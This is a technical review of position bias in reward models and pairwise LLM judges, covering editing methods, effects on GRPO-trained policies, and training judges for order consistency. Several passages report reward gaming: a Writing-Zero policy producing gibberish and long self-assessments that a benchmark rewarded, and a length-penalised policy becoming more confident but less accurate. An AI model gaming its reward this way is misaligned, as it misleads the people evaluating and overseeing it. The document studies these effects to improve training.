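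Causal attention may also explain why the models favoured different positions. Ziqi Wang, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that it generally favours distant text. The four newer reward models build on language models with causal attention, and all of them favoured the first option, which is furthest from the answer. DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions and so lacks causal attention, favoured the last option. This evidence is suggestive at best, since DeBERTa also differs from the others in age, size and training data.

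### A preference for a letter or for a place

The lettered format cannot distinguish a reward model's preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A, because the first option is always labelled A. The letter appears in both the prompt and the candidate answer. A model trained on many correct answers labelled "B" could prefer that letter wherever it appeared in the list.

Writing the options as running text removes the letters, so any gap in accuracy that remains must come from the place. For Skywork-Llama-8B on maths, the gap was if anything larger without letters. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.6 across lettered places, so no two of them could differ by more than about 21 points, and the running-text gap was 24.3. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, accuracy differed by at least 30 points between some pair of lettered places, but by only 4.4 points between first and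 last place in running text. Most of its lettered bias may therefore be a preference for certain letters, or for one of the middle places, which the running-text test did not measure.

Letters and positions also have distinguishable effects when language models write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where the models put the correct answer. When the options had letters, Llama models often put it at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first position across models. This result supports the distinction, but because writing a question differs from scoring an answer, it provides little evidence about the size of either effect in a reward model.

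### Removing the direction that carries position

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining. In most scalar reward models, the final layer, called the reward head, is a single vector w. The model computes a list of numbers at the last token, called the hidden state h, and the score is the dot product w·h, plus a constant in some models. If moving the right option from last place to first shifts h in a consistent direction, subtracting that direction from h should remove the effect on the score.

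To find the direction, the researchers set aside about 500 questions from each dataset (1,172 from BigBench) and ran the reward model on correct answers to them. For running text, they averaged the hidden states for prompts that listed the right option first, did the same for prompts that listed it last, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the difference-of-means direction p:

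p = (mean state with right option first − mean state with right option last) / length of that difference.

They then subtracted from every hidden state its component along p, an operation called projection:

edited h = h − α (p·h) p.

For position, they set the strength α to 1, which removes the component completely. For lettered options, they computed one direction per letter, made the directions perpendicular so that no component would be subtracted twice, and removed them all.

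An example with only two numbers in the hidden state shows the effect. Suppose the average state is (2.6, 2.8) when the right option comes first and (2.0, 2.0) when it comes last. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so it is p. Let the reward head be w = (2, 1). Before the edit, the two average states score

2 × 2.6 + 2.8 = 8.0 and 2 × 2.0 + 2.0 = 6.0,

so first place is worth 2 points. The components of the two states along p are 3.8 and 2.8. Subtracting 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from the first state and 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from the second gives (0.32, −0.24) both times. Both now score 0.4, and the bonus for first place has gone.

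The edit can also remove useful information. Suppose a right answer differs from a wrong one by (1, 0). The original reward head scores the right answer 2 points higher, but the edit reduces that lead to 0.8 because (1, 0) partly overlaps with p. A difference of (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to p, is worth 1 point both before and after the edit. The method therefore works best if the model stores quality and position in perpendicular directions, which its training does not guarantee.

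### Where the edit worked

The next table shows the effect on maths questions, in the same units as before, and on general accuracy.

| Reward model | Lettered spread | Running-text gap | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 37.2 → 8.7 | 26.4% → 24.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 2.4 | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 7.5 → 2.5 | 85.4% → 85.3% |
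| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 18.2 → 16.2 | 79.8% → 79.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 24.3 → 19.1 | 89.4% → 89.4% |

DeBERTa improved greatly, but it is the model a developer would be least likely to use. Even before the edit, its average score on RewardBench 2 was only 0.005 higher for good answers than for bad ones.

The edit had modest effects on the four newer models. Across the four datasets, it significantly reduced the spread in five of their 16 lettered results. In running text, it significantly reduced the gap in six of 16 results and significantly widened it in two, including Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU, where the gap rose from 3.3 to 5.5 points. Fein and colleagues list Skywork-Qwen-0.6B among the models whose bias fell in both formats, but the edit did not significantly reduce the spread in any of its four lettered results. For the strongest model, the edit did not change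 the lettered spread and left about four fifths of the running-text gap on maths.

The study nevertheless classes position, length and expressions of uncertainty as biases simple enough for a linear edit, unlike flattery and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles. Part of the evidence comes from classifiers that predict the right option's place from the hidden state. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 and fell to between 0.51 and 0.54 once the researchers removed a single direction.

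These figures are weak evidence that the edit will work, because a classifier can use information in the hidden state that the reward head does not use. The classifier reached 0.89 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, yet the edit barely changed the lettered bias. It reached only 0.65 for DeBERTa, where the edit removed most of the lettered bias on maths. With α at 1, the edit changes a score by (w·p)(p·h), which is close to zero whenever w and p are nearly perpendicular. A difference of means also captures only the average shift. If being listed first raises the scores of numerical answers on some questions and lowers them on others, the effects cancel in the average and the edit does not remove them. Fein and colleagues did not establish which of these problems, if either, explains the failures.

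### What the accuracy check leaves open

The RewardBench 2 check was meant to show that the edit does no harm elsewhere. Mean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the rounded figures for the individual models average 69.6% after the edit. In a statistical test, the drop was within a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard, but no newer model lost more than 0.7 points.

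Training also depends on the size of the score gap between answers. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 shrank from 10.68 to 6.94 after the position edit, although accuracy hardly changed. If every gap shrank in that proportion, the ideal KL-penalised policy would change as if the penalty λ had been multiplied by about 1.5. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation when computing advantages, which would cancel a uniform shrinkage but not an uneven one.

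Fein and colleagues did not train a policy to test whether it picks up the position bias or whether their edit prevents this. They ran a best-of-n test only for their length edit. A policy reads the same list of options as the reward model, so it can learn to recommend whichever comes first. Shuffling the options across training prompts would not remove this incentive, because the policy would still see which option came first in each prompt. A developer could instead score each answer under several orders of the options and average the results. With four options, rotating the list four times puts every option in every place once, which cancels a fixed bonus for place but takes four times as many scoring calls. Reordering is harder when the options are embedded in a user's prose, and the projection needs no extra calls.

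Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In a follow-up paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B with an added length penalty. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. A length penalty is cruder than a projection, and the result doesn't show that a position edit would have similar side effects.

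Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of benchmark answers can always distinguish a successful edit to a reward model from one that shifts the policy towards another bias or lowers true quality. They construct four starting policies for which the reward, the edit and every benchmark result are identical, but training leads to different outcomes. They recommend using the edited reward for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then measuring several biases in the resulting answers.

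### Editing the reward head

Two other methods from 2026 edit the reward head and leave the hidden states alone. With a linear head, this is the same operation in a different place. Subtracting α(p·h)p from the state gives the same score as replacing w with

w − α (w·p) p.

In the two-number example, the new head is (0.8, −0.6), and it gives 0.4 for both of the original average states.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, choose the direction differently. They start with pairs of answers matched in length and structure, one good and one with a planted flaw such as a fake legal authority or a missing step of reasoning. They keep only the pairs on which the reward model scored the flawed answer higher, and average the shift in hidden state from good to flawed. This filter finds directions that the reward head uses. The average cosine between the head and the direction, which is zero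 for perpendicular vectors, was −0.05 with all the pairs and 0.24 with only the misjudged ones. Estimating p only from questions on which moving the options changes the winner might similarly help with position bias, but neither team tried it.

HARVE raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by an average of 21.1 percentage points across eight reward models in the categories it targeted, and beat the better of two fine-tuning baselines by 13.7 points. The researchers tuned α separately for each model and chose values from 1.10 to 2.50. Any value above 1 reverses the model's response along the direction instead of just removing it. In the two-number example, an α of 1.25 would turn the 2-point bonus for first place into a 0.5-point penalty. Position is not among HARVE's 13 categories, and the researchers did not train a policy against the edited rewards.

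A developer using HARVE must name the target in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user). For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked edits without needing to know which answers people prefer. On three benchmarks that set style against quality, combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

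BiasReducer is the only one of these head-editing methods with results from a trained policy. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. The policy's average answer length grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, an independent judge, rated the quality of the edited-reward answers at 4.53 out of 10, against 4.29 for the original-reward answers. For a small Llama policy, the edited reward also produced shorter answers of almost the same quality. BiasReducer's list of target biases also omits position. Adding it would require a new kind of measurement, because an option's place depends on the prompt as well as the answer, while a word count needs only the answer.

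## What an order-sensitive judge does to the policy it trains

A pairwise judge only compares answers, so a developer who uses one as the reward needs something to compare each new answer (the candidate) with. Usually this is a reference answer to the same prompt, and the reward is the judge's probability that the candidate beats the reference. The candidate can go in either of two slots in the judge's input, and a position-biased judge gives it a different reward in each.

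Let Δ be the quality difference between candidate and reference, in the log-odds units of the Bradley–Terry model, and let b be the strength of the bias. The reward is

sigmoid(Δ + b) in the favoured slot, and sigmoid(Δ − b) in the other slot.

Suppose b is 1, close to the 1.1 that the SummEval estimates imply for GPT-4o-mini. Suppose also that one candidate is as good as the reference (Δ = 0) and another is slightly better (Δ = 0.5).

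| Slots | Reward at Δ = 0 | Reward at Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without bias | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Both candidates in the favoured slot | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Both candidates in the other slot | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Random slots, unlucky draw | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With both candidates in the favoured slot, the rewards rise but the better candidate still scores higher. This holds for any b, because the sigmoid always increases. The gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.09, but GRPO largely undoes this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A fixed slot therefore does fairly little harm if the judge returns probabilities and the bias is moderate.

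Position bias compresses some score gaps more than others. Candidates at Δ = 1 and Δ = 2 score 0.88 and 0.95 in the favoured slot, but 0.50 and 0.73 in the other. A developer who can run only one order would do better to put the candidates in the unfavoured slot, where the scores of good candidates are further apart.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, count the flattening of the sigmoid as an advantage. Once an answer clearly beats the reference, further improvement adds little reward, so the policy has less incentive to exploit errors in the reward. In the favoured slot, position bias can flatten the reward before an answer beats the reference. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the SummEval estimates imply a bias b of about 4.7. An answer no better than the reference would then score 0.99 in that slot, and improving it could add only about 0.01.

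### Random slots and both orders

Many developers shuffle the order instead. If they toss a coin for each candidate's slot, four combinations are equally likely, and in one of them the worse candidate gets 0.73 while the better one gets 0.38. This reversal can happen whenever the candidates differ in quality by less than 2b.

Over many tosses the rewards average 0.50 and 0.60, so the ranking is right in the long run. But each toss moves a reward by more than 0.2 in one direction or the other, about twice the gap between the two averages. (If the judge returns a randomly sampled winner and no probability, the coin toss adds no further variance, and the only loss is the smaller gap.)

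Because GRPO compares answers only within a group, a developer could pick a slot at random for each prompt and put every answer in the group in that slot. This would preserve the ranking within the group and use both slots about equally often across prompts, without adding judge calls.

Averaging the judge's scores over both orders gives the two candidates 0.50 and 0.60 every time, but takes twice as many judge calls. Xu, Zuo and colleagues compute their policy's reward this way, comparing each answer with a fixed reference. An answer identical to the reference then scores exactly 0.5, because swapping two identical texts leaves the judge's input unchanged and the two probabilities being averaged add up to 1. However, a strong bias shrinks the gap between scores, and averaging does not restore it. With b at 4.7, the two candidates in the example would get 0.500 and 0.505. Averaging the log-odds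 instead would recover the full gap in this model, but it would also magnify small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1.

More comparisons reduce the noise too. In *Teach-to-Reason*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about chest X-rays. A judge compares the model's reasoning with ten reference explanations in random order, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins. Random ordering puts the model's reasoning first in exactly five of the ten comparisons only about a quarter of the time, so some imbalance usually remains. Always putting it first in exactly five would remove the imbalance without adding comparisons.

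### When every answer gets the same reward

Win-or-lose verdicts make position bias much more damaging. Suppose the judge returns only a winner, and always picks the answer to which it assigns a probability above 50%. A candidate in the favoured slot then wins whenever Δ is above −b. If b is 1, candidates with Δ of −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 all win and score 1, so every advantage is zero and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal. In the other slot all four lose, and the advantages are again zero. With an unbiased judge, only the two candidates with positive Δ would win.

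Assigning slots at random replaces the tie with noise. All four quality differences are smaller than b, so the slot alone determines each verdict. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns these random verdicts into full-sized advantages. This is arguably worse than a tie, which leaves the policy unchanged.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) queries the judge in both orders and averages the two verdicts. The judge, part of a system called Rubric-ARM, first receives a list of criteria that another model has written for the prompt. It then compares each candidate with a reference, which is the answer the policy produces by picking the most likely token at every step. A candidate scores 1 if it wins in both orders, ½ if it wins in one, and 0 if it loses in both. In the example,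 all four candidates would score ½. Averaging stops the position bias from adding noise, but the judge also provides no information about any candidate within b of the reference.

If the judge samples its verdicts at random, equally good answers are less likely to all get the same verdict. For eight answers as good as the reference, the chance of this is 0.8% without bias. If all eight appear in the same slot, it rises to 8% when the bias b is 1 and 93% when b is 4.7.

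*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that would reveal this problem during training. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group with identical rewards. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 54%, but the group is not uniform and still provides some signal.

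One experiment compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. Policies trained on ratings had the higher average score in ten of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, even though ratings made that judge less accurate. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The experiment suggests that ties may matter for training, but it doesn't test position bias, because the judges scored one answer at a time.

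Teach-to-Reason's basic reward checks the final answer, so it gives no signal in a group where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. In such groups, Han and colleagues use comparisons to split the answers by their share of wins against the references. They make the losing side as large as possible while keeping its share of the group's total score below 23%. A single comparison can therefore decide which side an answer falls on, and the answer's position could decide that comparison. When the basic reward does distinguish the answers, comparisons can change the size of an advantage but not its sign, which limits the damage from position bias.

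### Position bias in Writing-Zero's judge

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba tracked position bias in a judge while training it, then used the judge to train a policy. They wanted to improve creative writing, which has no exact check, and focused mainly on Chinese. The judge, built on the open model Qwen3-32B-Base, reads a prompt and two answers, writes criteria suited to the request, criticises both answers, and scores each from 0 to 10.

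To teach the judge this format, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 1,000 labelled pairs in both orders. Claude gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time, although the better answer came first in half of the prompts. The researchers kept only the pairs on which Claude agreed with the label in both orders, which left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples counting both orders.

The judge fine-tuned on these balanced examples was still biased, even though Claude's verdicts had been filtered for consistency. It favoured the second answer, whereas Claude favoured the first. Neither position won more often in the examples, so the bias probably came from the underlying model, though Jia and colleagues did not test this.

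The researchers then trained the judge with GRPO. The judge received +1 for scoring the preferred answer higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with a reduced reward for a lead of less than two points. The training data contained the pairs in both orders, so a judge that always chose the second answer would be right half the time and gain nothing overall. During training, the share of verdicts for the first answer moved towards 50%.

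The average settled, but the share still varied from batch to batch. To steady it, Jia and colleagues weighted the advantages of correct verdicts. If the preferred answer came first, they multiplied the advantage by

(verdicts for the second answer in the batch) / (half the batch size),

and if it came second, they used the number of verdicts for the first answer instead. Suppose the judge picks the second answer in 70 of 100 verdicts. Correct verdicts for a first-placed answer get a weight of 70/50, or 1.4, and correct verdicts for a second-placed answer get 30/50, or 0.6. The judge therefore gains more from being right about the slot that it has been neglecting. At an even split both weights are 1. The weighting visibly reduced the variation between batches.

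A 50% share, like a preference fairness of zero, means little without position consistency, and the reported curves show only the share. After training, the judge agreed with the labels on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday copywriting pairs, so position could still have decided many individual verdicts.

Tied groups also cut the judge's training short. The researchers discarded every prompt on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all correct or all incorrect, because such groups give GRPO no signal. Late in training this removed more than 95% of prompts, and the researchers stopped training before accuracy had clearly levelled off.

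### How Writing-Zero trained its policy

To keep the reference answer useful as the policy improves, Jia and colleagues pick it at random from the current group of answers. They had considered using the best answer from an earlier round, but the policy soon surpassed it. The judge compares the group's answers with the reference, and an answer gets +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 otherwise.

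This number is the advantage, with no group mean subtracted. Jia and colleagues argue that the expected advantage is already zero, since one random answer from a group should beat another about half the time. This requires ties to be rare, because a tie counts as −1. It also requires an unbiased judge or balanced slots. Jia and colleagues do not state which slot the candidates took. If the candidates always took the favoured slot and b were 1, equally good answers would win 73% of the time and the average advantage would be 0.46. GRPO would subtract that constant, but this method keeps it. Its effect cancels over many samples, but within one batch it raises the probability of whatever the policy wrote.

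They also discard a prompt if the verdicts are too lopsided, meaning that at least 13 agree in a group of 16. This filter is meant to catch unusually strong or weak references, but position bias could trigger it too. If the 16 comparisons were independent and the answers equally good, an unbiased judge would trigger it about 2% of the time. A judge with b = 1 would trigger it 34% of the time if the candidates always took the favoured slot. Some of the harm from position bias would therefore be lost prompts, mostly those with evenly matched answers, rather than wrong updates.

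The table compares policies trained with this judge to policies trained with GRPO using a scalar reward model. WritingBench is a public test. The in-house scores come from a separate reward model whose ratings closely track human judgements.

| Starting model | Reward used in training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | none | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
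| Qwen3-32B-Base | pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | none | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | scalar reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The score of 8.87 is misleading because that policy had begun to write gibberish that WritingBench did not penalise. Its answers also included an average of 417 units of text explaining how well they met the request, compared with 58 for the policy trained with the judge.

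For the fine-tuned model, human raters compared answers to 166 prompts. They preferred the judge-trained policy on 47 prompts and its starting point on 13, a clear improvement. When they compared the judge-trained policy with the one trained on the scalar reward, they preferred the judge-trained policy on 28 prompts and the other on 18, with 120 ties. That difference could easily be chance.

The scalar reward model was more accurate than the judge on held-out creative-writing pairs (64.7% against 57.5%), but the policies trained with it did worse on the in-house test. The two methods differ in the kind of reward, the training algorithm and the amount of preference data, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. It also can't show how position bias affects the policy, because Jia and colleagues tested the position weighting only on the judge and did not train a second policy with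 an unweighted judge.

### Order effects in preference labels

Position bias can also reach a policy indirectly. A judge labels pairs of answers, and developers train a scalar reward model on those labels. The reward model passes any swap test, but it can have learned from labels that depended on the order of the answers.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 models to label pairs of summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies. The labeller's probabilities for "1" and "2" showed how strongly it preferred each answer. To reduce position bias, they repeated each query with the answers swapped and averaged the two probabilities for each answer. They trained a reward model on these averages, then used it to train a policy.

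On summaries, the largest labeller chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In those cases, the largest favoured the first position 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest favoured the second 91% and 99% of the time. A developer who replaced the largest model with either of the smaller ones would have reversed the direction of the bias and made it more frequent.

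Graded labels keep information that is lost when only the winner is recorded. Suppose a labeller gives the second-listed summary 90% when y is second and 80% when x is second. It picks a different winner in each order, so a rule based on winners would record a tie. The averaged label gives x 45% and y 55%, which still favours y. This may help explain why even the smallest labeller was useful. Human raters preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest labeller's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

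Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06, including queries in both orders, compared with $0.67 for a human label, so the second query was easy to justify. *HRLAIF* (2024) also has its labeller score each pair in both orders and averages the scores.

Rubric-ARM offers a stricter option for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Xu, Liu and colleagues keep only the pairs for which the judge picks the same winner whichever answer comes first. This removes contradictory labels, but also many close pairs, which teach finer distinctions. Developers can also train the judge to be consistent, as in *J1* (2025).

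### Random order and order tied to the source

If nobody averages or filters the labels, the effect of position bias depends on how the developer ordered the answers. For the two answers about bread, whose true quality gap is 0.8, and a judge with b = 1, random order lowers the better answer's share of verdicts from 69% to 65%. A reward model fitted to many such labels would learn a gap of about 0.64, a fifth smaller than the true one. It would still rank the answers correctly, but with some loss of precision.

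Now suppose the two answers come from different models and the developer always lists the newer model's answer first. If the judge favours the first position, the labels imply a gap of 1.8 when the newer model wrote the better answer, and −0.2 when it wrote the worse one. The reward model isn't given the original order, so it learns to assign the extra point to whatever distinguishes the newer model's answers, such as length or formatting. In the ideal KL-penalised policy, with λ at 0.5, an extra point multiplies the odds of that style by exp(2), or about 7.

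This happens even when position is only partly correlated with which model wrote the answer. If the newer model's answer comes first in three quarters of the pairs, the judge will prefer it to an equally good answer 62% of the time, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn an advantage of 0.47 for the newer model.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI labeller's reward as the true reward plus a bias δ(x), such as a preference for long or confident answers. The policy learns to maximise both. Position bias only partly fits this description, because a developer can turn it into noise by shuffling the answers, which doesn't work for a length preference. The policy also can't choose its slot in the judge's input the way it can choose to write a longer answer. It can exploit position bias only through something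 it controls that correlates with the slot, such as the newer model's style.

Correlated order also affects how the bias is measured. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on judges of generated images, calls the output of an order-sensitive judge a "spurious reward signal". It measures the problem as accuracy in a benchmark's original order minus accuracy with every pair swapped. This works if the better image is usually in the same position in the original order. If the better image comes first in exactly half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first image scores 50% in both orders, so the measured bias is zero.

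### Evidence from trained policies

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of position bias on a final policy. That would require comparing policies that differ only in how the developer handled answer order, and the available comparisons all change something else as well.

The closest test of how an order-sensitive judge affects the policy it trains comes from Lee and colleagues. Their smallest labeller chose the same position on 56% of pairs when the order was swapped. They trained one policy through a reward model fitted to this labeller's pairwise labels, averaged over both orders. They trained another by having the labeller rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no second answer to compare. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on direct ratings 60% of the time. Position bias in the pairwise labels may have contributed, but Lee and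 colleagues instead point to information lost in fitting the reward model and to the reward model becoming out of date as the policy changed.

In another test, they trained two policies on labels generated with different prompts. The first set of labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time and the second 78.0%, and raters preferred the policy trained on the second set 59% of the time. If two points can matter that much, uncorrected position bias could matter too. But the test compared only one pair of policies, and the preferred policy's reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise found that higher-quality judgements did not always train better policies, so a developer can't infer from a judge's flip rate how much its position bias will harm a policy.

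The missing experiment would use one judge to train four copies of the same policy, varying only how the candidates are placed: in a fixed slot, in a random slot chosen separately for each answer, in a random slot shared by the whole group, or in both orders. Each copy would get the same number of judge calls, and human raters would compare the results without knowing which copy produced them. With a strongly biased judge that returns only winners, a fixed slot should produce ties that stall learning, and choosing a random slot separately for each answer should add the most noise. With a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose SummEval estimate implies a b of only about 0.2, the four policies might be hard to tell apart.

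## Training judges to give the same verdict in both orders

A developer who controls a judge's weights can try to remove its position bias through training. This could avoid the need to query every pair twice, but unlike PINE, training doesn't guarantee the same verdict in both orders. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 have made judges more consistent, though not always more accurate.

### Why accuracy in one order can mislead

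Xu, Liu and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers in a fixed order, with every pair reversed, and with a random order for each pair. They included their own judge, Rubric-ARM, and two other open judges that reason before answering, RRM-7B and RM-R1-7B. In the tests in the table, judges choose which of two answers follows the user's instructions better.

| Judge | Test | Fixed order | Every pair reversed | Random order |
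|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | PPE-IFEval | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| RRM-7B | IFBench | 30.2% | 74.2% | 53.2% |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen-2.5) | InfoBench | 81.8% | 69.9% | 71.3% |
| Rubric-ARM | PPE-IFEval | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Rubric-ARM | InfoBench | 86.1% | 87.9% | 86.1% |

On PPE-IFEval, RRM-7B beats Rubric-ARM by almost 5 points with the responses in one order and loses by 42 points when the order is reversed. Neither score alone is a good measure of RRM-7B's accuracy, which averages 52.7% over the two orders, barely better than random guessing.

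Such gaps arise when a biased judge meets a lopsided test. Let q be the share of pairs that list the better answer first. If the judge's accuracy is A when the better answer comes first and B when it comes second, and the pairs are otherwise alike, then

accuracy in this order − accuracy with every pair reversed = (2q − 1)(A − B).

A gap of 46.2 points then requires the better answer to be in the same place in at least 73% of pairs. A small gap doesn't prove that a judge is consistent, because the gap vanishes whenever the better answer comes first in half the pairs (q = 1/2). Rubric-ARM's two InfoBench scores differ by only 1.8 points, but its verdict could still change on anywhere from 1.8% to 26% of pairs.

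Xu, Liu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability to shuffling the answers during training, but they did not train a version without shuffling. Averaged over six tests, Rubric-ARM's accuracy varied by 1.3 points between answer orders, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also writes criteria but learned only by imitation, varied by 2.5 points, so the written criteria may explain much of the stability.

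A stricter score counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. If the judge can't declare a tie, this score and position consistency together determine two other useful figures:

average accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ × (1 − position consistency)

share wrong in both orders = position consistency − share right in both orders.

A judge that flips a coin has an average accuracy of 50% but is right in both orders on only 25% of pairs.

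### Extra reward for being right twice

The most direct approach is to reward a judge for verdicts that stay correct when the answers are swapped, as *J1* (Whitehouse et al., 2025) does. *R3-SQL* (Han, Jeong et al., 2026) adapts this idea for a judge that compares two database queries written for the same question. The judge sees each training pair, one correct query and one incorrect, in both orders.

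Let v be 1 if a verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v′ be the same for the verdict in the other order. The reward is

R = v + c × v × v′,

where c sets the weight on consistency. Han, Jeong and colleagues use c = 0.5 without tuning it, so a wrong verdict earns 0, a right one earns 1, and a right one that survives the swap earns 1.5. They report that this objective improved robustness to input order by 11.9 percentage points. Agreement on the wrong query earns nothing.

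### A penalty on unequal probabilities

Xu, Zuo and colleagues train their judge on human labels instead of using reinforcement learning. The judge answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. Each batch contains both orders of every pair, and the loss includes a penalty for treating them differently. If p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the better answer when it comes first, and p₂ is the probability when it comes second, the loss for one pair is

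loss = −½ (log p₁ + log p₂) + c (p₁ − p₂)², with c = 0.1.

Suppose p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.4. The log terms contribute 0.57 to the loss and the penalty contributes 0.016. The penalty alone would pull the two probabilities together, lowering the 0.8 as well as raising the 0.4. The log terms push both towards 1 and dominate at this weight. Xu, Zuo and colleagues keep c small to preserve some difference between the positions.

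After training on 261,760 human comparisons, the judge was about equally accurate in both answer orders on familiar data (68.3% and 68.4%), but its accuracy differed by almost 4 points between orders on unfamiliar prompts (74.4% and 70.5%). When its probabilities were averaged over both orders, it scored 69.5% on familiar data and 74.4% on unfamiliar prompts, higher than a scalar reward model's 65.8% and 70.9%.

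These results don't show how much the penalty helped, because Xu, Zuo and colleagues report neither position consistency nor a run without the penalty. Even with nearly equal scores of 68.3% and 68.4%, the verdict could still change on up to 63% of pairs when the order is swapped.

### Comparing verdicts across the two orders

Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts, so it can fail to correct position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and a developer samples 16 verdicts in each order. All 16 are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. Every verdict in a group therefore gets the same reward, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Uniform groups like these also cut short the training of Writing-Zero's judge.

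Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, link the two orders with a method called equivalent initial state GRPO, or EIS-GRPO. A right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with 0.5 added or subtracted for format. Each verdict's advantage is the sum of two terms:

advantage = (R − mean over both orders) / SD over both orders + (R − mean in this order) / SD in this order.

For the judge that always picks the first answer, the pooled term is +1 for every right verdict and −1 for every wrong one, so the bias now produces a training signal. The next table shows a judge with a milder bias, which is right in 12 of 16 attempts when the better answer comes first and 4 of 16 when it comes second.

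| Verdict | Pooled term | Within-order term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, better answer first | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Wrong, better answer first | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Right, better answer second | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.73 |
| Wrong, better answer second | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Correct verdicts get the largest boost when they are in the order that the judge usually gets wrong. The pooled term alone would boost them no more than correct verdicts in the easy order. Xu, Zhou and colleagues say this is why the pooled term failed when they used it alone.

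They trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing open judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and reading-comprehension questions. The table shows results on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming every verdict was readable.

| Training method | Position consistency | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
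|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting judge) | 68.9% | 49.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| Imitating a larger model's verdicts | 62.9% | 42.9% | 20.0% | 61.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 68.3% | 46.6% | 21.7% | 62.4% |
| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced overall | 73.4% | 52.0% | 21.4% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 77.7% | 51.7% | 26.0% | 62.9% |
| Pooled term alone | 69.4% | 49.1% | 20.3% | 64.4% |
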